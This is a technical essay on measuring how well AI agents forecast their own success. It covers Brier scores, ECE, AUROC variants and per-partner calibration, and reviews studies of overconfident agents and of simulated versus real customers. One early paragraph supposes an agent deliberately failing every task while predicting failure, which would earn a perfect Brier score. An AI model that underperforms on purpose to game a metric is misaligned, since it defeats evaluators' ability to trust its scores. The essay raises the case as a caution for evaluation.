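Suppose the true probability of success is p and the agent states c. With probability p it succeeds and its loss is (1 − c)². Otherwise its loss is c². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the agent states. The second is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise, so the agent minimizes its expected loss by stating the true probability. If it doesn't know the true probability, it minimizes the loss it expects by stating the probability it believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

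In the running example, the agent states 90% when the true probability is 60%. Its expected loss is 0.24 + 0.30², or 0.33, while an honest forecast of 60% would have an expected loss of 0.24. Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome is essential. With the absolute difference, the expected loss would be 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%, so the agent would do best to claim certainty.

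Using the Brier score to judge forecasts assumes that the agent can't change the outcome to suit its forecast. An agent that failed every task on purpose and always predicted failure with certainty would get a perfect score of 0. The Brier score should therefore be read alongside the success rate.

### A worked example with 200 episodes

An agent succeeds in 90 of 100 episodes with familiar partners and 50 of 100 with unfamiliar partners, or 70% overall. The table compares three ways it might have forecast these results. The last two columns give the average forecast minus the success rate, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

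| Forecast | Pooled ECE | Pooled Brier | Pooled AUROC | Gap, familiar | Gap, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | −20 | +20 |
| Always 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | +40 |
| 90% for familiar, 50% for unfamiliar | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that always forecasts 70% has a pooled ECE of zero, because all its forecasts fall in one bin and it succeeds 70% of the time. Yet its forecast is 20 points too low with familiar partners and 20 points too high with unfamiliar ones. Its Brier score is 0.70 × 0.30² + 0.30 × 0.70² = 0.21. The agent that always forecasts 90% has a Brier score of 0.70 × 0.10² + 0.30 × 0.90² = 0.25.

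The agent that forecasts 90% or 50% has a Brier score of 0.09 with familiar partners and 0.25 with unfamiliar ones, for an average of 0.17. Its AUROC can be found by pairing each of the 140 successes with each of the 60 failures, which gives 8,400 pairs. In 4,500 of them, the success was with a familiar partner and the failure with an unfamiliar one, so the forecasts rank them correctly. The reverse is true in 500. In the remaining 3,400, both forecasts are the same, and these ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or about 0.74.

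*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* uses a standard decomposition of the Brier score that explains these differences. The score equals uncertainty plus reliability minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, so it is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 for all three agents. Reliability, despite its name, measures calibration error. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different success rates. The agent that always says 90% has a calibration error of 0.20² = 0.04. The agent that says 90% or 50% has a resolution of 0.04, because each group's success rate is 20 points from the overall rate.

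The 0.04 difference between the first and third agents is what *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls grouping loss. It arises when an agent gives the same forecast to cases whose true chances differ, and pooled ECE doesn't measure it.

### Scores for each group of partners

The example shows why a developer should report scores separately for each group of partners. The same cancellation occurs in real data from Lin and colleagues, where the groups are steps in a search rather than partners. They had an agent answer 300 questions by searching for information, and asked it at every step how likely its final answer was to be right. Its forecasts averaged 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high by the sixth. A single adjustment for all steps reduced the pooled ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

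Multicalibration formalizes this requirement by requiring forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) points out that a model could be perfectly calibrated overall while being too sure of academic citations and too unsure of state capitals. The groups may overlap, as *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) explains, so one customer could count as both a first-time caller and an impatient one. However, calibration within the listed groups doesn't guarantee calibration for a kind of partner that nobody thought to include.

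The signed gap, shown in the last two columns of the table, is often the most useful number for each group. Lin and colleagues recommend it alongside the worst group's ECE because it shows the direction of the error and needs less data.

Brier scores need more care because they depend on how predictable the outcomes are. The agent that says 90% or 50% forecasts both groups' success rates correctly, yet its Brier score is 0.09 with familiar partners and 0.25 with unfamiliar ones. A reader who saw only those scores might wrongly conclude that it judges itself worse with unfamiliar partners. It is fairer to subtract p(1 − p), the score that a constant forecast at the group's own success rate p would get. This agent then scores 0 with both groups, while the agent that always says 90% scores 0 with familiar partners and 0.16 with unfamiliar ones, the square of its 40-point error.

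### Four ways to compare attempts

AUROC also depends on which attempts we compare. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a language-model agent attempts each of a set of simulated household tasks several times and states at every step how likely the attempt is to succeed. A forecast from a successful attempt may be higher than one from a failed attempt because the task is easier, because the attempt is going better, or because the forecasts come from different points in the attempts. Hathidara defines four comparisons to separate these explanations.

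Pooled AUROC compares forecasts from any step of a successful attempt with those from any step of a failed one, so all three explanations remain possible. Between-task AUROC replaces each forecast with the agent's average for that task, which removes differences between attempts at the same task. It shows whether the agent gives higher forecasts on tasks it tends to complete. Within-task AUROC compares only successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of task difficulty. Depth-matched AUROC also compares them only at the same step number, so it shows whether the agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

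The table gives results for an agent based on the model Qwen2.5-7B, before any training to improve its forecasts. The last row gives the results of ranking earlier steps above later ones, without using the agent's forecasts.

| Comparison | All steps | First three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.740 | 0.689 |
| Between-task | 0.884 | 0.825 |
| Within-task | 0.651 | 0.606 |
| Depth-matched | 0.633 | – |
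| Pooled, using only the step number | 0.817 | 0.499 |

Over all steps, the step number predicts success better than the agent's forecasts do, because failed attempts last much longer and so most late steps belong to failures. This advantage disappears in the first three steps, which almost every attempt reaches. If an agent's forecasts drift during an attempt, its average for a task over all steps will also reflect how long the attempts lasted. The between-task score over all steps therefore can't quite measure difficulty alone, although Hathidara treats it that way. The score for the first three steps is a safer measure of difficulty.

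Going by that figure, the agent is good at predicting which tasks it will complete but only slightly better than chance at predicting which attempts at a given task will succeed. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, did about as well between tasks (0.830) but scored 0.456 within them. The within-task scores use only about 20 of the 128 tasks, because a task counts only if the agent both succeeded and failed at it. Hathidara's training method also mainly improved the ranking of tasks in this environment.

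### Comparing partners

Hathidara's tasks have no partner, so the following extension is our own. With partners, a successful attempt may also have the higher forecast because the partner is easy to work with. We can isolate the partner's effect in the same way.

Within-partner AUROC compares successes and failures with the same partner, then averages over partners. It shows whether the agent can predict which requests will go well with a given partner. Between-partner AUROC replaces each forecast with the agent's average for that partner, and shows whether the agent can predict which partners it does well with.

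The 200 episodes show how much the two can differ, if we treat each group as one partner. Suppose half the requests in each group are easy. With familiar partners, the agent completes all 50 easy requests and 40 of the 50 hard ones. With unfamiliar partners, it completes 35 easy ones and 15 hard ones. The totals are still 90 and 50. One agent forecasts by partner, as before. Another forecasts only by request, giving 85% for easy ones and 55% for hard ones, which are the correct rates over both groups.

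| Forecast | Pooled AUROC | Within-partner | Between-partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 50%, by partner | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 85% or 55%, by request | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Both agents have a pooled ECE of 0 and similar pooled AUROCs. But the forecasts of the agent that forecasts by request don't reflect that unfamiliar partners are harder. It is 20 points off with each group, in opposite directions, like the agent that always forecasts 70%.

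Statisticians have made similar splits for other purposes. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of bias in medical data, writes the overall AUROC as a weighted average of the scores within and across groups. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) argues that the score within a hospital matters most when doctors use a prediction to decide whom to treat there. The right score for an agent also depends on the decision. A supervisor choosing which of one client's requests to check needs the within-partner score, while a company choosing which clients to give the agent needs the between-partner score.

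Between-partner AUROC can still mislead if unfamiliar partners bring harder requests, because an agent that recognized only the hard requests would seem to recognize the partners. To prevent this, every partner should be given the same requests, and a success with one partner should be compared with a failure with another on the same request. An agent that considers only the request will give both the same forecast and score exactly 0.5. If the agent updates its forecast during the conversation, the forecasts should also be compared at the same message number, or differences in conversation length could again be mistaken for insight.

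## Asking the agent for its forecast, and what agents answer

The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask for one. A developer can ask before, during or after the attempt, and can ask either the agent doing the work or a separate copy of the same model.

Only a forecast made before the attempt can stop a bad attempt from starting. But a model that reasons before it replies may solve a short task in its hidden reasoning, in which case it is judging an answer it already has. Barkan and colleagues therefore turned reasoning off when they asked for forecasts on short programming tasks.

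A forecast made during the attempt lets a supervisor step in, but the extra questions can disrupt the work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three ways of having an agent report its uncertainty as it works, across five models and five benchmarks. The average success rate was 28.6% with the simplest method and 27.0% with the most elaborate. GPT-5.1's forecasts were too high on all five benchmarks with every method, which weakens the case for accepting a lower success rate in return for forecasts.

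A forecast made after an attempt can't save the cost of that attempt, but it can still be used to decide whether a person checks the result. Kaddour and colleagues measured the cost of such forecasts for software repairs. An ordinary review took about 13 steps and 23 cents per repair, while a review in which the agent looked for faults before giving a forecast took about 23 steps and 52 cents.

Some methods use evidence besides the agent's answer. *MetaCogAgent* (2026) combines the confidence an agent states before a task with its past success rate on similar tasks, and treats a large difference between the two as a warning. Mammen and colleagues predict success from the model's internal representations, which requires no extra prompts or repeated runs. In their tests, this worked better than methods based on the text the model produced. But both approaches learn from past results, so with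 a new partner they may predict the success rate the agent had with earlier partners.

The agent may not be the best forecaster of its own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how they would behave in various evaluations, and the best self-prediction method reached an average correlation of 0.24 with their actual behaviour. When the models were given a record of their own past behaviour, the correlation was 0.19. A different model given the same record reached 0.28. These results concern behaviour rather than success, but they suggest that a developer with a record of the agent's work should also try giving that record to another model.

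### Forecasts for software repairs

Kaddour and colleagues gave three models the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. For each attempt, a separate agent running the same model predicted whether the repair would pass the tests. This agent could read the code but not run it, so it couldn't test the repair itself. Before the attempt it saw the task and the existing code, and afterwards it also saw the proposed repair.

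| Model | True success rate | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average forecast is far too high, and the errors are mostly overestimates. Across all methods, agents gave failed repairs at least a 70% chance of success in 62% of forecasts, but gave successful repairs less than a 30% chance in only 11%.

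A simple alternative is to ignore the agent's forecast and predict the model's average success rate for every task. This would have given Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores in the table's three forecast columns were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. The comparison is a little unfair because it requires knowing the success rate in advance, but it shows that the forecasts needed correction before they could be useful as probabilities.

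They might still have ranked the tasks well. The next table gives the AUROC for each kind of forecast, with 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| Model | Before | After | After looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

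For all three models, the forecasts made before the attempt ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary forecasts made afterwards, even though the later ones were based on more information. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these differences is statistically significant. Most of the intervals also include 0.5, so many of these forecasts may rank tasks no better than guessing.

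Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair draws the reviewer's attention away from how hard the task is. In one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the forecast of success beforehand was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting without being able to look it up. The reviewing agent raised the forecast to 82% after seeing a tidy repair, but the repair failed.

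### Forecasts that change during the task

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts when an attempt was 25%, 50% and 75% complete.

| Model | Forecast at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | True success rate | AUROC at 25% | AUROC at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% | 0.62 | 0.52 |

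The forecasts fell by about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so a supervisor could not rely on a fall as a sign that an attempt was in trouble. Claude's fell by 46 points in successful attempts and 38 in failed ones, so stopping the attempts with the largest falls would have stopped some of the better ones. Gemini is a partial exception, since its ranking improved as the work went on.

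The decline brought the averages closer to the true rate. At their best, the forecasts of GPT and Claude during the task had an ECE of 0.19, lower than after any kind of final review. This was partly lucky timing, because Claude's average fell past the true rate and was ten points too low by the last checkpoint. In real use, a developer also can't ask at exactly 75% of an attempt, because nobody knows in advance how long it will last.

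Barkan and colleagues found the opposite drift in some models. They ran ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, with a limit of 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the agent had to state how likely it was to succeed. They told it that accurate forecasts mattered more than success. Even so, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so.

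The Sonnet models' forecasts became better at ranking successes above failures over the first steps, then became worse at it than they had been at the start. The forecasts rose quickly on tasks the models went on to complete. They rose more slowly on the other tasks but kept rising, until the two groups were hard to tell apart. A supervisor who relies on a falling forecast to spot a stuck agent might therefore never see one. Asking the agent to reflect on its finished work restored some of the ranking ability for several Sonnet models. The final forecast ranked tasks significantly better than the first-step forecast for only four of the ten models, and models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others.

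The two studies differ in ways that could explain why forecasts fell in one and rose in the other. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the agent assessed its own work as it went along. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent assess a partial attempt and told it to look for signs of confusion. They also used different models and harder tasks than Barkan and colleagues did. A developer would need to test the model and prompt they plan to use before assuming that its forecasts will drift in a particular direction.

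### Asking for faults first

A reviewer that has to decide whether a repair is correct tends to list the repair's good points. Kaddour and colleagues tried telling the reviewer to find bugs before giving a forecast. In one case, a repair was meant to add an identifier missing from an online library's search results, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and given the repair an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to find bugs gave it 25%, because it noticed that later code would still leave the identifier out.

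Across all tasks, the fault-finding prompt reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Such a gain can come from lowering every forecast, which helps when forecasts are too high, or from lowering the forecasts for failed repairs in particular. To find out which, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the prompt lowered forecasts for successful and failed repairs.

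For GPT, the prompt lowered forecasts by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 points on failed ones, so it added almost no information about which repairs were bad. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated forecasts into probabilities, did much better. Applied to the ordinary reviews, it reduced the ECE to 0.01 at less than half the cost per review. Chance alone would usually produce a larger error on 100 new tasks, so this figure probably overstates how well the method works. Scaling also can't improve the ranking of forecasts, and with an AUROC of 0.58, most of GPT's rescaled forecasts would have to lie fairly close to its average success rate of 35%. If a new partner changed that rate, those forecasts would all be wrong in the same direction.

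The prompt may have helped the other two models more. It lowered Gemini's forecasts by 18 points on failed repairs and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Neither difference is statistically significant, but a developer using a similar model has some reason to run the longer review.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either, because agreement between overconfident models is weak evidence of success. Counting a forecast above 50% as a prediction of success, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks before the attempts, but were right on only 13% of those. After the fault-finding reviews, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

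### What agents learn from failure

An agent might forecast better if it could see how its earlier attempts had turned out. To test this, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine of their one-dollar contracts in a row, each for one short programming task. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It could see all its earlier contracts and their results.

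Every task was either one that all the tested models could solve or one that none could. Barkan and colleagues used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so the next task always had a 50% chance of being solvable, regardless of earlier results. A model couldn't use those results to predict the next one, but it could learn from them that it was failing far more often than it expected. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable tasks would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

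GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts a little and accepted far fewer contracts, reaching the ideal rate of about half by the fifth contract. Its profits rose even though it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but every model's average forecast stayed above 50%.

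The instructions may have added to this caution, because they told the model to remember its failures and treat them as signs of overconfidence. A customer-service agent that starts each conversation afresh would have no such instructions and no record of its failures, so its forecast could stay the same even after a hundred difficult customers.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models make roughly rational decisions given their mistaken forecasts. They tested whether the models, as rational agents should, accepted a contract whenever their forecast was above some threshold and made choices that fit a utility function that rises with wealth. A utility function measures how much an agent values each amount of money. Nearly all the decisions followed a threshold, which could vary with the money earned so far.

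The threshold result is good evidence, though the model gave its forecast and its decision in the same short reply, which makes it easier for them to agree. The utility function adds less than it seems to. At the threshold p, the agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so for an agent with wealth w and utility function u,

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Rearranging this shows that gaining the next dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times as much to the agent as keeping the last one. With a threshold of 70%, the next dollar is worth 0.43 times as much. The ratio is positive for any threshold between 0 and 100%, so the utility function always rises with wealth. Any agent with such thresholds therefore passes the test.

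The models' thresholds were mostly above 50%, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. An agent that had learned to distrust its own forecasts would also have high thresholds. In either case, the agent's choices can improve while its stated forecasts remain too high, so a developer should record both.

### When success depends on an opponent

None of the tasks so far involves a partner. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked ten models for forecasts that depend on another agent, although that agent is an opponent. They held 60 debates in each of four conditions. Each side gave three speeches and stated its chance of winning after each one.

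Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two sides' true chances add up to 100%, and debaters win half the time on average. An average forecast of 75% is therefore 25 points too high, whoever won. This is very useful here because the AI judges often disagreed with one another, and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

| Condition | Average opening forecast | Average closing forecast | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
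|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Identical models, told that they are equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, and told that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Identical models, told that they are equally capable, with forecasts public | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

The forecasts rose in every condition, even though each side had by then read its opponent's arguments. When the instructions gave the correct answer, the models' first forecasts matched it on average, but their later forecasts still rose.

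Each side gave its closing forecast after writing its own last speech and before seeing the other's, so two well-calibrated debaters who had each written an unusually good speech could both reasonably forecast more than a 50% chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to be so confident, but that is true only of their actual chances. Well-calibrated debaters would make up for these high forecasts with lower ones in other debates, and the averages in the table show that these debaters didn't. This holds even if one side has an advantage. The judges gave about 70% of the debates to the side opposing the motion, so a forecast of 70% might have been right for that side, but only if the other side's forecast was 30%.

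How much agents adjust their forecasts when told about the other agent matters most with unfamiliar partners. In an extra test, Prasad and Nguyen told the models that they were facing a highly skilled debater, though the opponent was another copy of the same model. A model that believed the description should have initially put its chance of winning below 50%. The average opening forecast was 63.9%, almost the same as when the instructions described the opponent as equally capable. The description did reduce the later rise in forecasts, from about 11 points to 7. Prompting the models to consider why the opponent might win limited the rise to 3 points.

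These models date from early 2025 or before, and debating is unlike helping a customer. Forecasts also have to be checked differently in a joint task. Because partners succeed or fail together, each partner's average forecast of the joint result should equal their shared success rate. If the averages differ, at least one partner is miscalibrated, but both may be wrong even if the averages agree.

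### Judging another agent's contribution

A small test by Kaddour and colleagues comes closer to a forecast about a partner. On 25 tasks, they had GPT and Gemini review each other's repairs as well as their own. GPT gave its own repairs an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini also rated GPT's repairs higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. Kaddour and colleagues take GPT's ratings as a sign that it favours its own work. However, GPT's success rate over the full 100 tasks was 13 percentage points higher than Gemini's, so both reviewers may have noticed that its repairs were better, even though they overestimated the chances of both models. If so, an agent can give higher forecasts to a more capable partner and still be badly wrong about how likely that partner is to succeed.

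In *CONCAT*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict when seeing another agent's answer will help. Several agents answer a question separately, read some of each other's answers and then answer again. Reading the other answers usually doesn't help. On a set of school mathematics problems, it turned a wrong answer into a right one in at most 17% of pairings.

Ma and colleagues predicted these corrections with a score that is zero if the two agents already agree and otherwise equals the other agent's average confidence. Its AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86, which looks far better than the forecasts for software repairs but may owe little to any assessment of how reliable the other agent is. An agent can hardly correct a mistake by reading the same mistake again, so nearly all corrections come from pairs that disagree. If all of them did, and 60% of the unhelpful pairs agreed, then checking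 only for disagreement would rank a helpful pair above an unhelpful one 60% of the time and tie the other 40%. Since ties count as half, the AUROC would be 0.80, which is within the reported range.

CONCAT's full method uses a more elaborate formula to decide which answers each agent should read. With Qwen2.5-14B, agents using this method answered 86.0% of questions correctly. Leaving out answers at random gave 85.8% and took less time. The confidence in both cases is the average probability of the words in an answer, so the agents never state a forecast. They also all run the same model. CONCAT is useful for making groups of agents more efficient, but it's weak evidence that an agent can judge an unfamiliar partner.

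### The missing experiment

No published study appears to ask a language-model agent for a separate forecast for each partner and then compare those forecasts with the results. The evidence from solo tasks and debates is indirect. It gives good reason to expect forecasts that are too high, but it doesn't establish whether they change with the partner.

Several studies come close to testing whether agents can forecast their success with unfamiliar partners. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one agent passes its answer to a second agent along with a probability that the answer is correct, and the second gives a probability for the final answer. But the second agent trains on the first one's reports, so its partner is familiar. *CollabSim* (2026) asks agents at every turn how well they understand their teammates' intentions, but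 not whether the team will succeed. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tests forecasts of success in customer service, but it uses the same simulated customer throughout to reduce random variation, so it can't show how well agents forecast when the partner changes.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) does vary the partner's reliability. In one of its tasks, a partner has a 70% chance of being good at a type of job. It succeeds 90% of the time if it is good and 30% if it isn't. The model can delegate a job to this partner or pay for a guaranteed result. The correct forecast for the first job is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30, or 72%. After one success, the forecast rises to 82.5%. A software change may then alter the partner's ability, which lowers the forecast for the last job to 73.5%. If the first job had failed, the forecast for the last job would be 51%.

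The model loses 12 points if the last job fails and can give up 3.5 points to guarantee success, so it should delegate only if it expects success more than about 71% of the time. If it is trying to minimize its expected loss, its choice shows whether its forecast is above or below 71%. Asking for the forecast too would show how far it is from the correct probability. But the instructions supply all the probabilities, so the model doesn't have to judge the partner from its behaviour in conversation.

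The benchmark in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) is a better starting point for the missing experiment. Each of its 240 tasks has three versions, in which the agent works first alone, then with a teammate who behaves well, and then with one who causes a problem, for example by withholding a fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut. The key teammate follows a branching script, so it reacts to the agent but behaves consistently across agents, and a program checks the result. Wu and colleagues count only tasks that the agent can complete alone.

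The benchmark tested 18 models, including several from autumn 2026. Gemini 4 Argon scored 96.8% with the well-behaved teammate and 76.6% with the difficult one. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 86.1% to 39.4%. The benchmark gives half marks in some negotiations. A developer could score these as yes or no instead, then ask the agent to forecast its result with each teammate.

The experiment should have the agent attempt every task with every partner. The developer should ask a separate copy of the agent for a forecast before the first message, after a fixed number of messages, and at the end.

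The main result should separate ordinary overconfidence from a failure to allow for the partner. One way to do this is to subtract one gap from another:

partner error = (forecast − success rate with unfamiliar partners) − (forecast − success rate with familiar partners)

In the running example, the customer-service agent succeeds with 90% of test customers and 60% of real ones. If it forecasts 95% for both, the gaps are 5 points for test customers and 35 for real ones, so the partner error is 30 points. If it forecasts 99% for test customers and 69% for real ones, both gaps are 9 points. It is still overconfident, but its partner error is zero because its forecast drops by the same 30 points as its success rate.

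The agent's knowledge of its partner should also vary. When it knows nothing, it can only forecast the average, so a partner error of 30 is not a fault. It should be able to do better once it sees an accurate description of the customer or a record of earlier conversations with that customer.

Such information can also change the success rate, so the solution that needs the fewest attempts is to show it only to the copy that makes the forecast. One set of attempts can then serve every condition, but the forecast is about an agent that has less information than the forecaster. A developer who plans to give the working agent the same information should run separate attempts with that information included.

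The experiment needs more attempts than most of the studies above. With 100 attempts per group and success rates of 90% and 60%, the 95% interval for the difference is about 30 ± 11 points. That is enough to detect the drop in the example but not a drop of 10 points. Narrowing the interval to ± 5 points would take about 500 attempts per group, or somewhat fewer if the comparison accounts for the tasks the groups share. The attempts should involve many different partners, since 500 conversations with one unusual customer would be weak evidence of how the agent will do with the next.

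Including some false descriptions would also be useful. Suppose the agent reads that a customer often leaves out details, but the customer behaves just like those in the test. An opening forecast of 60% would be reasonable. If the forecast is still 60% after ten messages in which the customer has answered every question, the agent is relying on the description and ignoring the conversation.

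## Choosing the partners to test with

The choice of test partners limits what calibration can achieve. An agent's error with real customers is the sum of two parts:

forecast − success with real customers = (forecast − success with test partners) + (success with test partners − success with real customers)

Calibrating the forecast with test partners removes the first part of the error but not the second, which depends only on how the test partners differ from real ones. Suppose the customer-service agent originally forecasts 99% for every conversation. After 1,000 conversations with test customers, the developer lowers the forecast to 90%, which is right for those customers to within about two points. The agent succeeds with only 60% of real customers, so its error with them has fallen from 39 points to 30. Another 10,000 test conversations would shrink the two-point margin but not the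 30-point error.

### What each kind of partner can miss

Testing an agent with a copy of itself requires only computing time, but the copy follows the same conventions, so self-play scores can be far higher than cross-play scores. Self-play results can also seem more reliable than they are. Seshadri and colleagues ran the 115 shop tasks of τ-bench three times with GPT-4o as the agent and each of four models as the customer. Success rates varied least when GPT-4o also played the customer, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, compared with 1.9 to 3.5 for the other models. Three runs are too few to establish the pattern, and a small spread doesn't show that the average is right for other partners.

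Using other models as partners costs little more. In the same runs, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A forecast calibrated with one would be about nine points off with the other. Testing with several models exposes this kind of error, but not errors that come from habits most models share, such as politeness.

Scripted partners take time to write, but they behave consistently with every agent and let testers introduce a chosen problem. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) points out that such behaviour usually comes from the designer's ideas rather than from data on real users. A script can therefore show what happens when a customer withholds a fact, but not how many customers do so. If an agent succeeds with 90% of cooperative customers and 40% of those who withhold a fact, it succeeds with 80% overall when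 a fifth of customers withhold one and 60% when three-fifths do.

Simulated users improvise, so they can cover more situations than a script at a similar cost per conversation. But they may not behave like the people they represent.

Testing with real people is the only way to settle how well the agent does with them, but it is expensive. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 340 participants for 35 to 40 minutes each, or roughly 200 hours in total. The participants were also acting, and someone paid to return an imaginary air purifier may be more or less patient than a customer who wants a refund. Recruitment also leaves people out. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, all participants lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language.

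### Shop customers in four countries

To get tasks of every difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. Each participant attempted four of these 18 tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and is far weaker than current models, so the success rates are out of date. The differences between groups of customers are more likely to apply to newer agents, though nobody has repeated the study with one.

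The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants and 50.0% of those with simulated customers on the same tasks. The overall gap looks small because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded with 30.8% of real ones. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five with simulated customers, it succeeded with 39.0% of real ones. The study's expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the size of the gap at each of the six difficulty levels, was 15.1 points.

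| Participants | Success rate | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two US groups was statistically significant, even after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but the differences between countries were not. All the speakers of Standard American English were white and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for African American Vernacular English speakers, although only 22 people were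 in the latter group. A forecast of 45% would be right for the US participants on average, but almost six points too low for Standard American English speakers and almost six points too high for African American Vernacular English speakers.

Conversations with real and simulated customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failures of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of those with real customers and 40.0% of those with simulated ones. They blamed the agent alone for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. An agent that learns to predict failure from simulated conversations will therefore see too few cases in which the customer misunderstands a question or follows only part of an instruction.

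### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues used all 165 shop and airline tasks, with the newer GPT-5.2 as the agent. They split their 451 participants into three separate groups, each covering all the tasks, so they could compare the groups with each other and with 31 simulators.

In the study, simulated customers behaved differently from real people in four broad ways. They had a more uniform and polite style, gave more information at the start, expressed doubt or certainty at unrealistic rates, and reacted to problems by calmly trying something else. The table compares GPT-4o in the customer's role with real people.

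| Share of customer messages that | GPT-4o | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Contain three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Change approach or request an alternative | 19.1% | 8.4% |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the real participant typed only a name and a postcode. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. The simulated customer finished in three turns, while the real one took eight.

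The researchers combine their comparisons in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they double the smaller of the simulated and human rates, divide by the sum of the two, and multiply by 100. The score for politeness in the table is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) = 48. The index averages the scores for the four kinds of behaviour with a score for matching the agent's success rates and another for matching people's ratings of the service. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people.

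GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, and lower with four models specially trained to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those four models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

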